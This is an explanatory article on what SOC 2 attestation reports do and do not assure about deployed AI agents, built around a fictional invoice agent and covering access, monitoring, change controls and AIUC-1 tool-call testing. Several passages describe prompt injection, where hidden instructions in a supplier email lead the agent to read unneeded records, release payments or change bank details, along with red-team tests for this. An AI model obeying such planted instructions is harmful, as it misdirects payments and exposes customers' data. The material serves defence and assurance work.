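# Assurance of what deployed AI agents do at runtime, and what attestation reports leave out

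## What an attestation report says and what a deployed agent does

An attestation report is an independent accountant's written opinion on claims that a company's management makes about its own controls. Controls are the routines a company uses to keep its systems in order, such as reviewing who has access to what, approving code changes before they go live, and following up on alerts. The attestation report that buyers of business software see most often is the SOC 2 report, which accountants issue under the rules of their US professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). It covers a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses to include them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

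Buyers ask for attestation reports because they cannot inspect every vendor themselves. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, said on a podcast by the law firm Jackson Lewis that most of the companies he speaks with are contractually required to have a SOC 2 report before they receive a customer's data. The customer hopes to get assurance, which is justified confidence that a system does what someone claims it does, based on evidence that people other than the operator can check.

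Much of this software now contains agents. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a human request for each one. For example, a fictional vendor has built an invoice agent into its finance software. The agent reads suppliers' invoice emails, queries the supplier records and prepares payments. For one customer, it makes about 5,000 tool calls (requests to other systems) a day. That customer also has the vendor's SOC 2 report. Whether the report is relevant to those calls depends on how such a report is produced.

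### How a SOC 2 examination runs

SOC 2 grew out of the misuse of an older standard, SAS 70. The security executive Lenny Zeltser recounts in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that the AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Companies then began to present SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although the provider chose which controls the auditor examined. From 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with three kinds of report. SOC 1 covers controls relevant to financial statements, SOC 2 covers security, and SOC 3 is a public summary of SOC 2. The new SOC 2 report came with a fixed list of criteria and a written statement for which management is accountable.

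An examination starts with the system description, a section of the report in which the vendor's management sets out the products, components and suppliers covered. The AICPA has criteria for what the description must disclose but prescribes no layout, according to its *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023). According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the vendor must explain its main promises to customers in enough detail for a reader to understand the scope, and referring to a description published elsewhere is often not enough.

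Management then makes a written assertion. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the three claims it contains when the report covers a period: that the description presents the system as the vendor designed and implemented it; that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that the vendor met its "service commitments and system requirements"; and that the controls operated effectively throughout the period. Service commitments are the vendor's promises to its customers, and they matter a good deal for agents because they affect which controls are examined. If the invoice vendor has promised to keep supplier data confidential, the examination concerns controls that serve that promise. If the vendor has made no promise about which payments the agent may prepare, the customer should not expect the auditor to add one.

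The vendor designs its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they achieve the outcomes listed in the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for the compliance-software company Secureframe, counts 61 criteria, of which 33 belong to the Security category that every SOC 2 report must include. Each criterion has a number, such as CC6.1 in the series on access. Each criterion also has "points of focus", characteristics that an auditor may consider, but EY stresses that a vendor need not meet every one.

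The criteria in force date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the points of focus in 2022. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA has published a draft replacement with new points of focus on AI. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. The AICPA is also seeking comments on new criteria for the system description, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. For now, a SOC 2 report on software that includes an agent will normally be based on the 2017 criteria.

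Next the auditor tests the controls. Suppose the invoice vendor states that a manager reviews access to the supplier records every quarter. The auditor can ask the manager whether she does this, or check the files for her sign-off in the quarters being tested. Ratcliffe advises buyers to find out which method the auditor used, since a test should involve more than asking. If one review never took place, the auditor lists an exception. The report may then describe what went wrong and how the vendor fixed it, though Ratcliffe says the fix must have come within the audit period. An exception does not by itself make the overall opinion unfavorable, because the auditor also weighs how serious it is and whether other controls made up for it.

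Here the auditor tests the quarterly review. Nobody looks at individual tool calls unless the vendor has a control for reviewing them and the auditor samples how that control worked.

The report contains the description, management's assertion, the auditor's opinion on that assertion's three claims, and a list of the tests with their results. AICPA rules restrict its use to the vendor and to parties who know enough about the system, including how it interacts with customers and suppliers, to read the report properly. This restriction appears right after the cover in OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* (2026). A customer who does not know that its finance software contains an agent hardly knows the system well enough to qualify.

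### Dates, suppliers and the customer's own part

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the system description and on the design of the controls at a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period. For the invoice agent, a Type 1 report could establish that on 30 June the vendor had a suitably designed control that sends large payments to a person for approval. Only a Type 2 report could establish that the control had worked since the previous July.

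Published reports differ in the periods and categories they cover. Mango Practice's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026), on software that accountants use to run their firms, covers only the Security category, from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. OneTrust's covers security, availability and confidentiality from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Neither includes processing integrity, which is the category to ask about for software that prepares payments because it covers whether a system processes transactions completely and accurately.

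Few vendors run everything themselves. The invoice vendor, for instance, rents its agent's model from another company, which auditors call a subservice organisation. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* describes the "carve-out" method, under which the vendor excludes the supplier's services from its description and from the examination, but must still state what the supplier does and what types of control it expects the supplier to have. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and gives an opinion that covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. If the invoice vendor carves out the model company, the vendor's auditor will not have tested how that company stores invoice text or approves changes to the model. The customer can read what types of control the vendor expects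 there, but needs the model company's own report, if there is one, to learn whether they work.

Compass IT Compliance notes that under both methods the vendor must identify "complementary user entity controls", which are the controls it assumes the customer operates. In ordinary finance software, these customer-side controls include closing the accounts of employees who leave. For an invoice agent, they might also include deciding which mailbox the agent may read and setting the amount above which a person must approve a payment. If the customer doesn't operate these controls, it can be exposed even when the vendor's controls work exactly as the auditor found.

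Zeltser's main complaint is that the vendor both draws the boundary of the system and picks the auditor. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave out their weakest processes and to choose an examination period that avoids a bad stretch, while auditors who work fast and keep clients happy win repeat business. He argues from incentives and from what fellow security chiefs tell him, and gives no count of how often this happens. A report can also leave out a service without any bad faith by the vendor. Ratcliffe gives the example of a data centre that rents out space and also offers to manage its customers' machines. Some reports on such companies cover only the space, so a customer who buys the management service and files one of these reports has no evidence about that service. An agent that a vendor adds to an existing product can fall outside the report's description of the system in the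 same way.

Even inside the boundary, the auditor's opinion has limits. In the public SOC 3 report on PwC's own systems (PwC, 2023), the independent auditor writes that controls can give reasonable but not absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, commit fraud and bypass controls. The auditor also warns that the findings may not hold for future periods, because the controls may become inadequate.

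### Two things that an attestation report is not

An ISO certificate confirms that a company's management system conforms to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. arc42's *SOC 2* contrasts this with SOC 2, which results in an accountant's examination report rather than a certificate. The identity-verification company Regula has both. Biometric Update's *Regula completes SOC 2 Type II audit for identity verification products* describes a twelve-month SOC 2 examination of security controls for three named products and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for specified software management and engineering activities.

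"Attestation" has a second meaning in computer security, unrelated to accountants. In hardware or cryptographic attestation, a machine proves which software it runs. As the software loads, the machine computes a short digital fingerprint of it. A protected component then signs the fingerprint with a key that the component's manufacturer vouches for. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expect. A match gives them good reason to believe that the machine loaded exactly that software.

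This is strong evidence on a narrow point. For the invoice agent, it could show that the vendor's server loaded the program the vendor says it loaded, but not whether the program's access rights were sensible or whether the customer owed the payment the agent prepared at ten past three. An accountant's report covers the people and routines around the system and cannot establish which code is in memory at a given moment. Both kinds of evidence can be useful, but a vendor that offers "attestation" should say which kind it means.

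### What happens inside the invoice agent

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs in a loop around it. The model can only take in and put out text, so the program carries out actions such as opening a mailbox.

When an invoice arrives, the program sends the model a text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, whatever the agent has stored from earlier work, and the new email. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call in a set format, such as a query for the record of supplier 4471. The program carries out the call using a credential that the supplier database accepts, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The next output may be a call to compare bank details, and the one after that a call to prepare a payment. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the program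 reaches its step limit.

In this loop, the program sits between the model's output and any effect in the world, so a check there can stop a call. The input is a weaker spot because the supplier's email enters the model as text along with the vendor's instructions, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. A sentence in an invoice can therefore change the next tool call, which is called prompt injection when someone does it on purpose. The database will not catch this because it checks only whether the credential is valid for the record, not whether the query was needed to process the invoice.

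Most of the parts can also change while the vendor's program stays exactly as it was.

| Part | In the invoice agent | How it can change without a software release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that another company hosts | The host updates the model behind the same name, or the vendor changes one setting to point to a different model |
| Instructions | The vendor's text on how to handle invoices, with the customer's own rules | Someone edits the text |
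| Tools | Functions that read email, query supplier records and prepare payments | An administrator connects another system, or the operator of a connected system changes what its tool does |
| Credentials | Keys that the mail server and the supplier database accept | An administrator widens the rights that go with a key |
| Memory | The text of the current task and notes from earlier ones | Each run can add to it |

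A vendor can review edits to the instructions the same way it reviews code changes, and can fix the model at one version if the host allows it. Careful vendors may well do both, but the technology doesn't require it. Memory is harder to control this way because normal use changes it. Even if none of these parts change, a model may return different outputs for the same input.

### Controls then, actions now

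The difficulty is mostly that an attestation report covers controls over a period that has ended, but the customer wants to know what the deployed agent does as it runs.

Many months can pass between the tests and a customer reading the report. Mango Practice's examination period closed on 30 November 2025. If the invoice vendor's report had covered the same period, a customer who opened it on 1 August 2026 would have read about tests that ended eight months earlier, and the agent would have made about 1.2 million tool calls since then. Ratcliffe's hosts raised this problem for vendors in general, whose reports might be six, eight or twelve months old and predate new technology. He answered with the case of a client that had suffered an incident. The client's largest customer asked 360 Advanced to return and retest the controls whose failure had caused it, under a narrower kind of engagement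 called agreed-upon procedures. Retesting was sensible, but it came after the harm and would still have given the customer findings about controls.

The gap between what the report examines and what the agent does is harder to measure, and the profession is still working out its view. KPMG, announcing a webcast for auditors and vendors, wrote that both need to understand when AI is relevant to a SOC examination. Fitzgerald reports that guidance on applying the draft criteria to AI components is still in preparation. It therefore remains an open practical question whether a report on past controls can give the invoice agent's customer justified confidence in what the agent does today and, if not, what would.

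There are three main positions on how to assure agents. Some hold that the existing criteria already cover agents, because they set outcomes for access, change and monitoring that apply to any component, and that vendors and auditors only have to apply them properly. Others want to add requirements written for agents. The AICPA now has a stake in this approach through a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Still others think that a periodic examination comes too late, however good its criteria, and that assurance has to come from checks that can block a tool call before it takes effect and from records made while the agent runs.

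## The case that existing criteria already cover agents

People who think the existing criteria already cover agents start from the fact that the AICPA's criteria specify outcomes and leave the methods to the vendor. The audit firm Baker Tilly describes the criteria this way in its guidance on AI in SOC 2 examinations. PwC, commenting on an earlier revision, noted the responsible AICPA committee's view that the criteria offer "a great deal of flexibility in application".

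On this view, a vendor must achieve the outcomes the criteria require for the whole system it describes, and an agent is a component of that system, like the database or the login page. If the invoice agent can read records it doesn't need, the vendor has an access problem, whether a model or a clerk chose the query. An auditor who gives a clean opinion anyway has misapplied the existing criteria, and adding another won't fix that.

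At least one large audit firm, Schellman, says in *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) that it would apply the same principles to AI systems as to other systems, since both have logins, access rights and infrastructure. Its auditors would need a thorough understanding of the application's design, data handling, configuration and controls. They would then assess the risks, plan their tests to match and collect enough evidence for an opinion. Schellman adds that the AICPA has published nothing authoritative on the subject and that the attestation standards contain no exception for AI.

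The AICPA has also applied existing criteria to new risks before. In 2022 it revised the points of focus without changing the criteria, EY reported. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists, among the revised points, recovering equipment from remote employees who leave and immediately cutting off their access. Remote work had created new ways to lose control of a laptop, but the AICPA wanted the same outcome as before.

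### Access: CC6.1 to CC6.3

Under CC6.1, the vendor must protect its information with access controls in its software, infrastructure and architecture. The AICPA's points of focus for CC6.1 strengthen the case considerably because they cover software as well as people. The vendor should authenticate software before it reaches information, and should register and authorise it before issuing credentials. An agent is software that uses credentials, so a plain reading of the text includes it.

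The invoice vendor could meet CC6.1 by giving the agent its own account. The agent's database credential would open only supplier records, and network rules would let its program reach only the systems it needs. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, since prompt injection may override an instruction such as "never open payroll records".

The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, gives similar advice. According to Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026), the Council recommends enforcing access limits through independent controls, such as identity policies and network isolation, and keeping credentials out of prompts, outputs and logs. The guidance is advisory and concerns card payments, but the invoice vendor could adopt similar controls. The vendor's auditor could then export the agent's actual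 access rights, compare them with those approved, and check that a request for a payroll record fails.

CC6.2 requires the vendor to register and authorise users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials when the authorisation ends. For the invoice agent, this means the vendor must name an owner, record a dated approval, and remove the agent's keys when a customer switches it off. An auditor could check how long the keys kept working for each customer who switched the agent off during the period.

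This is harder when an agent has no account of its own and works under an employee's login. The security writer 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか*, calls such borrowed identities a blind spot in SOC 2 access management. If an agent uses an accounts clerk's login, a manager who reviews the clerk's rights will find them suitable for a clerk, and the log will show that the clerk opened the records. The vendor still seems to fall short of the criterion because it never registered the agent, but the auditor can only conclude this after learning that the agent exists.

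Under CC6.3, the vendor grants and changes access according to people's roles or the system's design. It must consider least privilege (no more access than a task needs) and segregation of duties (no one controls every step of a sensitive transaction). The invoice agent might therefore be allowed to prepare payments but not to release them or edit bank details.

More specifically, the PCI Council advises against combining sensitive data, outside communication and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. The invoice agent would combine all three if it could also reply to suppliers. Where a workflow needs all three, the Council recommends splitting the work among agents with different permissions. One agent could read the emails and pass on only the invoice number, amount and account number, and another could query the supplier records without seeing an email. An auditor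 could use each agent's credential in a test environment to try the actions the design rules out.

### Monitoring, changes and suppliers

Under CC7.2, the vendor must monitor components for anomalies that point to malicious acts, natural disasters or errors, and analyse them to decide whether they are security events. Covering errors is useful because an agent can go wrong without an attacker. The invoice vendor could raise an alert when the agent opens the record of a supplier that has sent no invoice, or prepares a payment to a supplier whose bank account changed last week. Baker Tilly suggests similar controls, including logging a model's behaviour and continuously checking it for anomalies. An auditor could read the alert rules and follow a sample of alerts to their resolution, or submit a suspicious invoice in a test environment and check whether it triggers an alert.

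The vendor decides what counts as an anomaly. If its alert rules cover only failed logins, the auditor may find that they worked all year, even though the agent used a valid key to read hundreds of supplier records without triggering an alert. A careful auditor would ask why no rule covers the agent, but auditors can differ in judging whether the design is suitable.

CC8.1 requires the vendor to authorise, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. On a natural reading, this covers most parts of the invoice agent that can change without a software release. For example, a second person would run the agent on 200 old invoices with known correct results before approving an edit to its instructions. Wolf & Company interprets the 2022 points of focus to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work, and Baker Tilly recommends tracking all model updates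 through formal change management.

For this criterion, it matters a lot which list the auditor samples from. If the sample comes from the vendor's change tickets, every change in it will have a ticket. By sampling from the revision history of the instructions instead, the auditor can find edits made without one.

CC8.1 is a poor fit for the hosted model and the agent's memory, because the vendor may have no control over the host's updates and no one will approve each new note in the memory. The PCI Council's advice to monitor and revalidate an AI system throughout deployment suits these parts better than approval in advance.

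The host comes under CC9.2, which concerns risks from suppliers and business partners. The invoice vendor could assess the host before signing a contract and yearly thereafter, and read the host's SOC 2 report. It could also agree with the host on how long the host may keep invoice text and how much notice it gives of model changes. An auditor could look for the dated assessments and for signs that somebody followed up on the exceptions in the SOC 2 report.

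The invoice vendor's description must state the controls it expects at the host only if the host counts as a subservice organisation. KSM's *What's new with SOC 2 updated AICPA guidance* explains that a supplier is one if the vendor needs the supplier's controls, in combination with its own, to meet its commitments. KSM finds this wording very subjective. If the vendor classes the host as an ordinary supplier, the customer may not learn that the agent's output depends on the host's controls.

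### Processing integrity

The criteria discussed so far belong to the Security category. Whether the agent gets an invoice right falls mainly under Processing Integrity, which is optional. This category requires the vendor to define what its processing should do, and to control inputs, processing and outputs so that the results are complete, accurate, timely and authorised. Baker Tilly writes that for AI applications this may involve controls over what goes into a model, how the model processes it and what comes out.

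For the invoice agent, ordinary code could compare each prepared payment with the purchase order and the bank details on file, and hold any that don't match. A daily count of invoices received against invoices handled would catch omissions. Financial Executives International (2026), announcing its *AI Framework*, prefers checking outcomes to auditing a model's inner workings. It suggests further controls for companies' own financial reporting, such as having people review outputs at important decision points, running test data with known answers, comparing the model with an independent second model, or using analytics to find anomalies. An auditor could rerun the known-answer test and repeat the payment comparison for a sample of payments.

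Human review is weaker evidence than it looks. The PCI Council warns that reviewers may trust AI output too much and overlook mistakes. If an auditor finds the manager's approval on every large payment, the auditor has evidence that the manager approved the payments, but not that she compared the bank details.

Schellman advises against using AI directly to generate financial statements, because AI often provides a "best guess" and the statements need a correct answer every time. An invoice agent doesn't quite do that, but the payments it prepares end up in the accounts, so the vendor would be sensible to let code or a person make the final decision on the amount.

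The mapping supports much of the case. Each criterion applies sensibly to the invoice agent, and an auditor could test all of these controls without new rules. But the mapping only describes what a conscientious vendor and auditor could do.

### Whether the agent is in the report at all

The vendor sets the scope of the examination. Prog Leasing (2026), for example, had an auditor examine its "Lease to Own Services System" from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. That report does not cover other software the company may run. If the invoice vendor describes an "accounts payable platform" and runs the agent as a separate service, the auditor will test the platform but not the agent.

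If the vendor's promises to customers depend on the agent, leaving it out of the system description would make management's assertion about that description misleading, and the auditor should object. This argument is strong for an agent at the centre of a service. It is weaker for one that the vendor sells as an optional extra or labels a preview, because the vendor can honestly describe a system without it. It doesn't apply to an agent that the vendor adds after the examination period.

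The choice of categories has a similar effect. An invoice vendor that chooses only Security can put the agent fully in scope and still avoid every processing-integrity test.

The customer can check the scope fairly quickly by searching the description for the agent, the company that hosts its model and the data it reads. If none of these appear, the auditor may have applied every criterion correctly to a system that doesn't include the agent.

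### Clean opinions that rest on different tests

Even when the agent is in scope, the criteria do not specify what evidence about it the auditor should collect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, pointed out in August 2026 that two vendors can both receive clean reports although their auditors tested different things. The points of focus are optional, so they don't require any particular evidence either. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* leaves the vendor and the auditor to determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

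The following thin tests could each support a finding that a control worked, if the auditor judged the control's design adequate.

| Criteria | A thin test | What it could miss at the invoice vendor |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Read the access policy and one quarterly review of staff accounts | The agent's key opens every customer's supplier records |
| CC7.2 | Confirm that the alerting software was running | None of the alert rules concern the agent |
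| CC8.1 | Check a sample of change tickets for approvals | Someone edited the instructions without a ticket |
| CC9.2 | Find the model host's SOC 2 report in the vendor's files | That report does not cover the service the agent uses |
| Processing integrity | Compare the number of invoices received and handled | The agent prepared payments for the wrong amounts |

The audit firms' guidance allows for such differences. Baker Tilly lists controls specific to AI, such as testing models for bias and watching for drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance. Schellman describes a general method and lets the risk assessment determine the tests. Both approaches fit the criteria, but both firms write about models and AI applications in general, so an auditor would still have to work out what to test about an agent's tool calls.

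A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists the tests and their results, so a customer can spot a thin test. This is a strength of SOC 2, but it only helps people who read that far. Zeltser describes how the report became a checkbox in vendor questionnaires and requests for proposals, where it matters only that the vendor has one.

Customer pressure may narrow the differences over time. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* predicts that reports will list more specific controls with set frequencies, auditors will test more deeply, and customers will send follow-up questions about reports that stay the same. The predictions concern security flaws that AI tools find in software. Customers could ask similar questions about agents, though it's hard to say how many will.

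### The AICPA's warnings about templated reports

An auditor may test an area lightly because they honestly judge that the risks lie elsewhere, but the AICPA is worried about auditors who make no such judgement. Many vendors prepare for SOC 2 with compliance platforms, software that helps them organise controls and collect evidence. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, says that some audit firms rely too heavily on these platforms and don't apply the professional judgement that the standards require.

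In May 2026 the AICPA sent an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other audit firms' work. The alert concerns firms whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Such engagements are "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects.

The alert also explains how to find them. Reviewers often need to compare files from several clients to spot a template. They should ask which platforms the firm uses and whether it finishes its engagements in a plausible time. If the answers raise concerns, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. A firm that fails may have to revise its quality system or have an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to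 contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose engagements.

The alert was one of several warnings. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy published *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, in which accountants warned that the push for high volume may reduce quality and objectivity. AICPA & CIMA's web page on these services, *System and Organization Controls*, directs audit firms to guidance on the ethical risks of business arrangements with SOC 2 tool providers.

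Templates are a particular problem for agents because a template written for ordinary business software will contain a quarterly review of staff accounts, but probably no control over the agent's instructions or the tools it can call. The vendor fills in the template, the auditor tests what is there, and neither notices what is missing. The AICPA's account of the alert does not give the number of nonconforming engagements, so it is unclear how often this happens. Peer reviewers examine finished work, so a customer may already have relied on a poor report by the time reviewers find it.

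Still, poor audits don't prove that the criteria are inadequate. An auditor who copies a template for access reviews could copy one for agents too, so any new agent requirements would have the same problem.

### An opinion on controls is not an opinion on actions

Even if the auditor is excellent and the agent is in scope, the opinion concerns the vendor's controls. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read all 3,000 of a customer's supplier records, because any supplier might send an invoice. One morning a manipulated email leads it to open 400 of them, and an alert goes off 20 minutes later. The credential was valid, someone had approved the instructions, and the monitoring worked as designed. The auditor could correctly find that all these controls operated effectively, even though the agent read 400 records for no good reason.

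Defenders of the existing criteria can reply that the vendor should have chosen better controls, and that the current rules already allow this. The PCI Council describes one option, in which an AI system performs authorised actions under monitoring without asking a person each time. The organisation using the system defines which actions are permitted, which need approval, when to shut the system down and how to reverse changes. For agents that can read unencrypted card data, the Council recommends explicit human approval of any action involving that data. If the invoice vendor adopted such limits as its own controls, an auditor could test them under CC6.3 and CC7.2.

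This reply is mostly convincing. If ordinary code refuses every query for a supplier that has sent no invoice, the auditor can test that code and the process for changing it. The customer then learns something from the result about each query that passes through the check, although it is a separate question how far a test of past operation supports a claim about today. But the criteria don't require the vendor to use such a control. A vendor that gives its agent broad permissions and relies on a quarterly review could also get a clean opinion, if its auditor considered that enough to meet the vendor's commitments.

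### The AICPA's drafts

In August 2026 the security consultancy Tevora (2026) still advised companies not to make major changes on speculation about new SOC 2 rules. On 28 October the AICPA announced its draft of revised Trust Services Criteria (Targeted News Service). According to Umesh, the draft combines overlapping criteria, drops those no longer needed, adds requirements in areas that need more attention and makes the wording more consistent. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG tells auditors to expect criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 engagements.

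Umesh lists the subjects of the new points of focus on AI and related risks:

- AI governance
- model monitoring
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

Several of these matter for the invoice agent. A supplier's email with hidden instructions is prompt manipulation, and choosing which payments to prepare is automated decision-making. But the list doesn't mention agents or the tools and credentials they use. An auditor would still have to derive limits on the agent's tool calls from the general criteria on access and monitoring.

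The AICPA's approach therefore comes close to treating the existing criteria as sufficient. It is revising the criteria, but as far as Umesh's account goes, AI appears only in the points of focus, as remote work did in 2022. If points of focus remain optional, a vendor could leave out the one on prompt manipulation and still meet the criteria. The omission would be harder to defend, though, because an auditor who had read the new text would have reason to ask about it. Separately, the AICPA is pursuing agent-specific assurance through the certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

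The proposed description criteria, which O'Bannon reported in November 2026, may matter more for the problem of scope. Prog Leasing's description follows the 2018 version. KPMG already counts management's description among the places where auditors and vendors need to consider AI. If the final criteria require vendors to name the agents in a product and state what data and tools they can reach, a customer could at least see whether the auditor examined those agents. Without that requirement, even good points of focus on AI won't help with an agent the vendor leaves out of its description.

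Either change will take time to reach the reports customers receive. If the AICPA approves the revised Trust Services Criteria, vendors may adopt them early. A vendor that waits for the effective date at the end of 2027 and begins its next twelve-month examination period in January 2028 would probably not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029.

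## The case for adding agent-specific requirements to attestation

People who want agent-specific requirements can accept nearly all of the mapping from CC6.1 to Processing Integrity. They object that each vendor and auditor has to work it out afresh, and that those who do it badly can still produce a clean report. They would keep the independent report and add a list of required checks on the agent.

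Cathy Cobey, who leads EY's work on responsible AI, made a similar argument in an AICPA webcast in July 2025. *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) reports that she expected assurance to need new industry-specific frameworks for what AI systems produce, as well as for how companies govern them. At the invoice vendor, a committee that approves the agent is part of governance. It can meet every month while an outcome, such as the share of manipulated emails that end in a payment to the wrong account, gets worse.

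Schellman would apply the existing SOC 2 criteria to AI, but it also says the SOC 2 categories don't necessarily cover fairness, bias, responsible and ethical use, or safety, and weren't meant to. It concludes that SOC 2 isn't a comprehensive framework for AI risk. These positions are consistent because a criterion on access can apply fully to an agent and still leave out most of what a customer worries about.

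Auditors are still useful for finding out how software behaves, partly because they may get access that customers can't. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points out that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. The invoice vendor won't show its code and logs to 500 customers, but it may show them to one auditor who owes it confidentiality. In the same article, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA adds that accountants follow standards on planning, judgement and scepticism that have gone through due process. The profession is arguing for its own services in its own journal, but the point about access doesn't depend on who makes it.

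The disagreement with defenders of the existing criteria is mostly about how much discretion to allow. A specific requirement leaves less room for a superficial test, but it may suit some products badly. Richard Jackson of EY says in the article that an AI system for booking holidays and one for heart surgery need very different tolerances, and that auditors will need to supplement any framework they use. Whether a specific requirement is worthwhile despite this drawback depends on what it makes people do, so the existing schemes need a close look.

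### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that sells insurance for AI agents and publishes AIUC-1, a standard for those agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact, according to Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, and more than 60 corporate security leaders belong to its consortium.

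On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced their joint certification. Accounting Today describes it as one independent review of AI safety and effectiveness that combines the two organisations' examination processes. AIUC-1 supplies the new part, and its requirement D004 is the clearest example of how AIUC-1 differs from the Trust Services Criteria.

D004 is a mandatory requirement on tool calls. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces its wording as of April 2026, before AIUC's third-quarter revision. The vendor must have outside experts test, at least every three months, for tool calls that involve "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope". It must produce a report on the tests as evidence, and should also keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence.

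A tester could send the invoice agent an ordinary-looking invoice email with a hidden instruction to release the payment at once. If the agent may only prepare payments, a call to release one is an unauthorised action. The tester could send a second email asking the agent to confirm another supplier's bank details, which would be restricted information, and a third saying that the supplier has changed banks, to see whether the agent updates the record without asking anyone. In each case the tester would record what the model tried to do and whether anything outside the model stopped it, because an agent that attempts a forbidden call and is blocked is safer than one that succeeds, but less safe than one that never tries.

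No Trust Services Criterion requires a vendor to have an outside party test its tool calls. An auditor might run such a test under CC6.1 or CC7.2, and a good auditor would. Under D004, a vendor doesn't meet the requirement if no outside party has tested its tool calls in the past three months, even if its auditor finds its policies adequate.

Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that received full accreditation in November, explains that before AIUC issues a certificate, an independent auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. The auditor's review matters because a vendor could submit for testing a copy of its agent with narrower permissions than the one its customers use. An auditor who compares the two configurations would notice the difference. A customer should ask whether the auditor made that comparison and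 when the auditor last reviewed the production system, because the three-month interval applies to tests of the agent's behaviour.

The amount of testing seems to vary. Schellman refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests for the certificate on its own agentic platform, aIQ Capture, including tests for prompt injection, hallucinations and content safety. The two may count differently, since one test could include several prompts. The choice of tests matters more than the number. A customer who fears that the invoice agent will misdirect a payment would learn little from 900 tests for offensive language.

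A buyer with both a certificate and a SOC 2 report has evidence about the agent and the company around it. A SOC 2 access review can check whether a former employee still has the password to the agent's server, which AIUC's prompts can't detect, but it can't show how the agent responds to a hostile email.

Combining them could also close gaps in scope. If the vendor's system description covers an "accounts payable platform" without the agent, and its AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agent, the customer has test results for the agent but no audit of who can edit its instructions. A single review could require both parts to cover the same system. That requirement may be the combined review's most useful feature, if the partners insist on it. Until the full launch, a buyer who receives both documents should compare their product names and dates.

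### STAR for AI and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which warned that two clean SOC 2 reports can rest on different tests, runs STAR, a public registry of security assessments of cloud services. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI. Vendors are assessed against the AI Controls Matrix, which in version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Most of the domains, such as identity, logging and suppliers, come from the CSA's older list of controls for cloud services, but model security is new.

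The Trust Services Criteria are so broad that a vendor can overlook an agent. Having many objectives makes this harder, because the questionnaire has separate questions about models, their inputs and outputs, and agents' permissions. The vendor has to answer them, and would have trouble explaining a false answer in a public registry later.

The matrix also divides responsibility among companies such as the model provider and the application developer. The invoice agent's vendor should therefore be able to state which controls it operates and which it leaves to the model's host. A SOC 2 report gives the customer this information only if the vendor classes the host as a subservice organisation.

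The assurance a customer gets from a registry entry depends on the entry's level. At the first level, the vendor fills in the questionnaire about itself and nobody outside the company checks the answers, so the customer gets hardly any assurance. At the second level, an outside body is involved, and the vendor can build on certification to ISO/IEC 42001. That certification requires an independent audit, but the auditor examines how the company manages AI. Neither level requires an outsider to test the invoice agent by sending it a malicious email.

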